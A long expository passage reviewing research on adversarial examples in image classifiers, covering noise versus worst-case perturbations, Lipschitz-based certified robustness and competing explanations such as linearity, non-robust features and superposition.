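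Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about whether near-linear behaviour is the main cause of their vulnerability. However, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root factor also holds, up to constant factors, for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also considered an attacker who can freely combine k random directions. The shortest distance to the boundary that this attacker can find is about √(n/k) times the shortest possible distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, 30 random directions reduce the factor from 55 to about 10, so even a very restricted search does much better than noise.

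### Noise and attacks on the same networks

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on MNIST digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from blank paper to ink, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still correct. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 left none correct. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of only 5.0% and 4.3% on the two small networks that had misclassified every adversarially changed digit. A linear classifier had an error rate of 15.6% under the same noise and 100% at an adversarial distortion of 0.062.

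If noise rarely finds the errors, training on noise should do little to remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with maxout networks on MNIST, attacking each with the fast gradient sign method:

| Images used in training | Error under attack |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% |
| With ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel | 86.2% |
| With a random amount between −ε and ε added to each pixel | 90.4% |
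| Unaltered, plus adversarial examples made by the same method | 17.9% |

The two noise-trained networks gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of more than 97%. The proposed explanation is that random noise tends to cancel out in the linear score. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, so a noisy training image is often no harder than the original, and in many cases the noise even lowers the loss. The 17.9% error rate probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because the fast gradient sign method is a weak attack on networks trained this way. The failure of noise training is much more certain, since even this weak attack defeated it.

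Training on stronger noise helps somewhat more. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that training on Gaussian noise with standard deviations of up to 0.4 moved the nearest errors moderately further away, although adversarial training moved them more. An attack can still reach an error that has moved outwards if the error remains within the attack's budget. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which training on random perturbations improved accuracy under noise but left worst-case robustness near zero.

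Researchers now often treat robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations as two separate properties. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a prediction remains correct under random perturbations, and compares 229 trained models on it. This measure is sensible for a camera with a noisy sensor, where nobody chooses the noise.

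### From noise errors to the distance of the boundary

Noise tests still carry some information about the worst case. Ford and colleagues showed how to extract it when the boundary is flat. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate under noise is therefore

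μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away, in any number of dimensions.

The length of the whole noise vector does grow with the dimension n, and is close to σ√n. For a 224 by 224 colour image this is 388σ, so a noisy copy is typically about 167 times as far from the original as the boundary is. Ford and colleagues give an example for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, where typical noise has length 5.54 but a 1% error rate implies an error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. Intuitions from everyday space fail because the two lengths are similar in three dimensions but very different in thousands.

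If the decision boundary is flat, an error rate of one in a million under random noise means the boundary is 4.75σ from the original image, and one in a billion means it is 6σ away. For the boundary to be as far away as a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which no feasible number of random trials could establish.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks fit the flat model. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary and noise-based training, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the model's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the model predicted from its performance on noise.

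The formula fits individual images less closely. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, reasonably close to the 0.189 at which PGD found one. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "poodle".

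The relation also does not hold for every network. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no better in noise. Nor does worst-case robustness guarantee ordinary reliability. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was about 55% accurate, while a network with ordinary training was about 85% accurate.

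Poor performance in noise is more informative than good performance. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% accurate on noisy test images. With that many errors in noise, some errors must be close to the noisy images, whether or not the decision boundary is flat.

### What holds for a curved boundary

The reason is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a geometric theorem from the 1970s. Let the error set be all the inputs that the network gets wrong, whatever its shape, and let μ be the share of an image's noisy copies that fall inside it. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

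−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. If the boundary has any other shape but the same error rate, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to an error.

The inequality limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy copies, but not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. With noise of σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, so it is about 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality. The clean image, however, is 5.7 from the nearest error, so no small perturbation can change its label.

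Real error sets don't appear to look like this. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through images and found that the boundary often resembled a straight line at the scale of the noise, though some slices were more complicated. Inferring from errors under noise that there are adversarial examples near the clean image depends on these measurements. Theorems that reach a similar conclusion for clean images usually assume simplified data distributions.

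The researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 PGD steps from each copy to search for the nearest misclassified image. In all five networks they examined, the distances to these errors were close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate, so the distances could not increase much unless the error rate fell.

### A guaranteed radius

Neither noise nor a failed attack can exclude an undiscovered error, but a Lipschitz constant can. Suppose that the scores have constant L, that the winning label leads by a margin M, and that the input moves by δ. The whole list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. The most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the winner and raise the runner-up equally, which reduces the margin by √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The label therefore cannot change as long as

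‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

To use this formula, a tester needs an upper bound on L. The usual method bounds how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplies these bounds to get one for the whole network. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can stretch a difference by at most the largest singular value of W. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a difference.

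Szegedy and colleagues computed these bounds for AlexNet's eight layers but did not multiply them:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000

Even with a comfortable margin of 10, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.000009. The guarantee is correct, but the radius is too small to include any change that an 8-bit image file can store. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest such change is one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel, which moves the image by 0.0039, more than 400 times the guaranteed radius.

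This doesn't prove that AlexNet is fragile. Suppose two layers each act on a pair of numbers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second number by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together they return the original pair, so the true constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product is also too high because it doesn't account for the specific shape of functions such as ReLU, whose slope is always between 0 and 1.

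The product bound can be far larger than the steepest slope measured. For one small network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 997.5, a tighter bound of 406.7 and a largest measured value of 27.9. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the product bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they could find at up to 200,000 images.

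They argue that the measured slope is much closer to the true maximum than the product bound is. In a densely sampled two-dimensional example, the steepest slope at the training points was 135.8, the steepest anywhere was about 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. But measured slopes do not give a guaranteed upper bound, because the function may be steeper between the samples. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes methods that find the exact constant within a small neighbourhood of an image, but they only work for small networks.

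Szegedy and colleagues stated in 2013 that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, but small bounds guarantee that they cannot appear. A bound gives this guarantee only if it is small relative to the margin. Dividing all of AlexNet's scores by 790,000 would reduce its bound to 1, but the margins would shrink by the same factor, so every label and every adversarial example would stay the same.

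A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust either. Brau and colleagues compare ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, using the same CIFAR-10 image. The constrained network has a margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of about 0.24. ResNet-56 has a margin thirty times larger, but a perturbation of at most 0.07 reduces it to zero.

### Networks built with small constants

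Since 2017, researchers have tried to control the Lipschitz constant during training instead of estimating it afterwards. Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so neither a single layer nor the whole network can increase the distance between two inputs. A common choice is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. Some methods add a penalty to the loss to keep the matrices nearly orthogonal. Others construct each matrix with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or adjust the training steps so that the matrices stay orthogonal.

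The network also has to learn large margins, because otherwise its certified radii are valid but close to zero. Typical losses therefore penalise any training image whose margin is below √2 · Lε, the minimum needed for a guarantee at radius ε. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) used the product of layer bounds during training, which encourages weights that keep the product small enough to be useful. Their method works for the L2 norm, but they found the corresponding bound loose for the L-infinity norm, which most CIFAR-10 attacks use.

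Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it guarantees the answer within the radius. If the calculation is sound, this is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their network with BRONet, a leading design from 2025, on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Artificially generated training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
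|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These guarantees are meaningful, but the radii are small. They are L2 distances, so 36/255, or about 0.14, is the length of the entire perturbation. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget, gives a perturbation about twelve times as long. The two LipNeXt rows also differ in network size, with 256 million parameters in the first and 512 million in the second, so the extra images do not account for the whole improvement.

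On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained partly on generated images, certified 40.7%. LipNeXt's advantage was clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained version certified 22.4% and the earlier network listed by Hu and colleagues certified 14.2%. Even a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by only about two-thirds of a brightness step.

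More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. They also report that nobody has certified a transformer, the attention-based design behind most current language models, at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Standard attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its slope can grow without limit. Some replacements have a bounded slope, but researchers have used them more to stabilise training than to certify answers. LipNeXt avoids attention and mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the data sideways.

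The certificates also depend on correct arithmetic. The power method, a common algorithm for finding a matrix's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below. If a program stops it too early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found exploitable errors in the reference code for the 2021 method of Leino's group. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for most of the test set.

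## Competing explanations of why networks are vulnerable

Networks trained in the ordinary way have decision boundaries very close to almost every image. High dimension explains why random noise rarely pushes an image across these boundaries, but it doesn't explain why training puts them so close. The reason matters for the second premise of the argument for stability, that a network which is accurate on unseen images has learned the categories. Some researchers think this premise is false because networks rely on other patterns that correlate with the labels. Others think that even a network that had learned the categories almost perfectly would make errors on images close to those it classifies correctly. Gorton and Lewis write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

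### Excess linearity

Researchers first guessed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear, perhaps in combination with overfitting. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. When a score is a linear function of the input, many tiny input changes aligned with the weights add up to a large change in the score. Designers deliberately make networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. ReLU units, for example, are linear on either side of zero.

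The evidence for the linear explanation was that attacks derived from a linear approximation worked well, and that linear models failed too. A shallow softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per digit, misclassified 99.9% of altered MNIST digits at a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues did not think deep networks had to be vulnerable. A network with enough hidden units can approximate any function, including one that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn such a function.

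Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear assumption directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their program finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. The line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many borders, so the two were not in the same region. For networks with ordinary training, the line found by the fast gradient sign method typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

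Many linear regions could still have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the adversarial image. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the path crossed fewer regions than in ordinary networks, sometimes only a fifth as many, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

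This is strong evidence against the claim that networks are literally linear between an image and its adversarial version, but weaker evidence against the idea that small effects accumulate. An attack only needs the slope along its direction to stay positive, and it can stay positive even when the gradient's thousands of components change a great deal. The linear approximation still has limits. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a single gradient step rarely produced the label the attacker had chosen, while repeated steps nearly always did.

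Another gap in the linear explanation is that the score itself may grow with the number of pixels, as the aligned shift in the score does. If each pixel is replaced with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, and a linear classifier gives each copy the original weight, the shift becomes four times as large. If the constant term is scaled to match, the distance from the score to the boundary also becomes four times as large, so the budget needed to change the answer stays the same. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to explain the vulnerability. Something must also make the network give weight to directions in which the classes differ very little.

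### Inevitability in high dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for a geometric explanation. They built an artificial task in which a network must classify points as lying on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, keeping every step on that sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

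A simpler network shows what can go wrong. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where z is the input in rotated coordinates, and answers "inner" if the sum is below 1. This rule is correct for every point on both spheres only if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random tests, yet more than half of its coefficients were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards an axis with a bad coefficient. This network is a clear counterexample to the second premise, because its accuracy was nearly perfect and its rule was wrong along most axes.

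Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any model of this data. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

In 500 dimensions, the upper limit on the distance to the nearest error is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only roughly doubles the limit. In 60 trained networks of three designs, the nearest errors were about as far away as the limit allows.

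However, the limit only applies to models that make errors. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned a perfect rule and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust method for the same task, which connects points that are closer together than a threshold. With the right threshold, points on the inner sphere form one large cluster and points on the outer sphere stay isolated, even after small perturbations. Adversarial examples in this task therefore result from how networks learn it, not from the task itself.

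Gilmer and colleagues also found that MNIST doesn't behave like the spheres. They described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with about the same accuracy to be around five times as robust.

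#### Limits for every classifier

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits that follow from a model's test errors from limits that follow from the geometry of the problem alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a limit that covers any classifier on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

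1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

Here U measures how concentrated the class is, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, the probability at ε = 1 is 99.97%, regardless of the number of pixels.

How much the formula guarantees depends on U, which is very large for real classes because they are highly concentrated. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image stays within half of its possible range, U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε is about 18, more than ten times the length of the usual perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, which concentrates the classes further.

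Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to separate the effect of pixel count from that of image complexity. They proved that if each pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the best achievable L2 robustness grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the L2 length of the image. So adding pixels does not in itself make a task more vulnerable. Networks for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also far more robust than networks for CIFAR-10, which has about as many values per image. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

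Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about how images are distributed by counting every possible image of a given size. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images. For any classifier and any interesting class, their theorem limits the share of images that keep their label when a small number of values can be changed. For 224 by 224 colour images, more than 99% of the class can be relabelled by changing at most 633 of each image's 150,528 values. This limit can't be made much stronger, because a classifier that labels images only by whether they are brighter than average comes within a constant factor of it.

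The theorem is correct but explains little about photographs. Almost all possible images look like static, so every photograph a person would ever take could belong to the robust 1%. The theorem also counts any change of label, even if the altered picture now shows something else, and it allows each of the 633 values to change from its minimum to its maximum. Dai and Gifford point out that it also applies to people, such as someone in a room who labels pictures on a screen. It therefore cannot explain why networks fail on pictures that people get right.

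Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) raise a more direct objection in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that images from different classes were always more than twice the usual budget apart in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, the smallest gap was about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm, while twice the usual budget is 0.06. If two classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can give every point within r of an image the same label as that image, and no point will need two labels. So there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images.

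That does not mean anyone can find it from the available training data. The gaps are between images in the collections, and a rule based on the nearest training image is robust around those images but poor at recognising new ones. Still, the objection is a reason to look for the problem in how networks learn the classes rather than in the geometry of the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere theorem is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

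### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. Training rewards any such pattern, whether or not people can see it. For a task with labels y = ±1, a pattern f(x) is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful pattern is a non-robust feature if an attacker can make that average zero or negative with small changes to the inputs. A network that uses non-robust features is accurate on ordinary images but fails when an attacker makes such changes.

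Their best-known experiment had these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose another label at random and perturb the image slightly until the network gives that label.
3. Relabel the image with the chosen label, so that a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

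The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless, a network trained on it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) reports that it scored up to 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about how the real classes differ.

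In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each label with the next one in a fixed order, so every dog picture had the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible content would therefore have scored close to zero on the test, but the new network scored 43.7%.

The journal *Distill* published several responses in 2019. Gabriel Goh found that some of the accuracy in the random-label version came from robust features, because the perturbations slightly strengthened visible traits of the target class. He found no such effect in the stricter version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, and described the original experiment as a special case of this. He interpreted the wrong labels as passing on some of what the first network had learned.

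Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. When he trained a new network on them in the same kind of experiment, it learned almost nothing that helped on ordinary images. So some adversarial examples are faults of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. Their experiment shows that networks can learn non-robust features and that common attacks exploit them, but not that every adversarial example works this way.

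Menn and colleagues dispute that the features are meaningless to people. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, generated using 270 networks and ten noisy copies of the picture. Averaging removed much of the noise and left faint outlines of the object. Twelve people who saw only these averages, rescaled to be visible, chose the correct class out of 20 about 81% of the time. The averaged perturbations also worked as attacks, reducing the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2% at a budget of 0.02.

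The averaging experiment shows that perturbations share a recognisable part, and that this part is enough to fool a network. But averaging discards everything the perturbations don't have in common, so the experiment can't show that the discarded part is harmless. Another network classified the objects from single, unaveraged perturbations no better than chance.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

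Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. Suppose that there are n training examples with d input values each, that the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1, and that the labels contain some unpredictable noise. If a network with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L is, with high probability, at least about

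L ≥ √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

A counting argument roughly explains the bound. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average at most inputs, so it can hardly fit noisy labels. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is around e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of these functions to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

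A network can memorise n labels with about n parameters, but it needs about nd parameters to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of input values and "smoothly" means with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 input values, nd is about 154 million. This theorem offers one reason why large networks might be easier to make robust. It also fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks gained little from adversarial training.

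The theorem gives only a necessary condition. It doesn't show that a network with enough parameters will be smooth, or that training will find the smooth solution. The smaller LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has more parameters than nd, but its certified radii are still small. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that typical images have adversarial examples nearby, since the function may be steep only away from those images.

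The theorem also assumes that smooth functions vary as little on the data as they do on a high-dimensional sphere or Gaussian. Photographs probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If so, the relevant d is smaller than the pixel count, but nobody knows by how much. The theorem covers only networks that fit noisy labels closely, so it doesn't apply if training stops before that point.

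### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of those lists. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more features if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. It works because most features are absent from any given input, so the overlaps seldom matter. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ with length 1, the reading for feature j is

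aⱼ + (the sum over all other features i of aᵢ · (vᵢ·vⱼ))

The second part is interference. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with the target, and their contributions add up, as aligned pixel changes do in a linear score. Elhage and colleagues proposed this link between interference and adversarial examples in 2022.

Gorton and Lewis tested the superposition explanation on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition indirectly by varying how often each feature appeared in the data. The networks represented more features when the features were rarer. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, interference between features was about twice as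 high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

Researchers cannot yet control or directly measure superposition in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, an 18-layer ImageNet network, using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition, although there could be another reason. Near the end of the ordinary network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images, but examples from the fast gradient sign method activated only 1.02 times as many.

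*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) made more precise predictions. In its artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers can recompute the answer after any perturbation. The network has to pass k classes through a layer of only m dimensions. The best perturbation can then be calculated from the weights alone. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best one, where 1 would mean the same direction. When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

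Superposition also predicts when attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in Stevinson and colleagues' data were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When related classes appeared together in a circular pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Natural images also have regular relations between classes, which could explain why networks trained on different images share vulnerabilities.

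They then tested vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed towards each class other than the original and the target. They correlated this with the pushes expected from the overlaps between classes in the last layer. Except for its first column, the table gives averages over five networks:

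| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 correlation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 correlation | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.34 | 70.2% |

The overlaps predict attacks well when the layer is very narrow, but the narrowest CIFAR-10 networks are also poor classifiers. With one dimension per class, attacks still succeed and the correlation is only 0.16, so overlaps between classes in the last layer explain little of the attacks' structure. Features in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments did not measure them. Overlaps can also predict attacks well in networks without a narrow layer. In one CIFAR-10 network, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and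 raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with plenty of capacity that may be a weakness other than superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition is the main cause, but accept that their experiments can't measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

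### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, making them robust should make them less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1. One input value matches it 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak values gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. Relying on the strong value alone gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. In this task, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

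Adversarial training has usually made networks less accurate on unaltered photographs, as it did with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. But in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced a network's test error on unaltered handwritten digits from MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78% error with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it.

The artificial task has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because its only robust value is wrong 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that photographs don't have this problem, at least at the usual perturbation sizes. The loss of accuracy on photographs may instead come from limited data or training methods. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust training can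 require many more examples than ordinary training.

Gorton and Lewis suggest a different reason for a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so removing it to gain robustness reduces the network's capacity. If they are right, the trade-off should shrink as networks grow, whereas no amount of extra capacity helps in the task that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

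### Which explanations can be true together

Most of the explanations are compatible. A network could learn fragile but predictive patterns from the data, pack them into overlapping directions because it has too few dimensions, and be close enough to linear for a gradient to reveal the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the other explanations, but they disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

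Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. In small networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, he made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and labelled the weak ones non-robust in advance. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to pack in. This single-author result is preliminary, and the experiment's design nearly guaranteed it. At one of the sparsity levels he used, the attacker's perturbation limit works out to about 1.3, while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2, so any weak feature was easy to erase. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about patterns in photographs.

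Researchers could get better evidence by changing one suspected cause at a time. If they could reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing its training data, the superposition account predicts that the network would become more robust. If the patterns in the data are themselves fragile, the network would stay vulnerable as long as it used them. The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because it contains no fragile patterns of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

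Experiments that change only the training data do less to distinguish the two explanations. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Both explanations predict this, because removing patterns from the data also leaves the network with fewer features to pack. Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between networks could distinguish them better. Two networks that learn the same patterns but arrange them differently should share adversarial examples if the patterns cause the vulnerability, but mostly not if the overlaps between features do.

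The parameter bound predicts that, among networks that fit noisy labels closely, adding training examples without adding parameters makes a smooth fit harder. The linear explanation predicts that more strongly curved networks resist attacks better, but measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest the opposite.

The strong claim that vulnerability is inevitable, because the images themselves limit robustness, is the easiest explanation to refute. It implies that no classifier can stay correct under perturbations much larger than those that fool today's best networks. A single system that did so on the same images would show that the limit is in the networks, and human vision is the obvious candidate.

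## How people respond to the same images

Researchers judge networks against human vision, but they cannot attack human vision in the same way, because PGD needs the gradient of the system under attack and no one can compute that for a brain. Instead, they compute a perturbation using networks and show people the altered image, so every such experiment is a transfer attack. As with networks, a failed transfer attack on people is only weak evidence of robustness.

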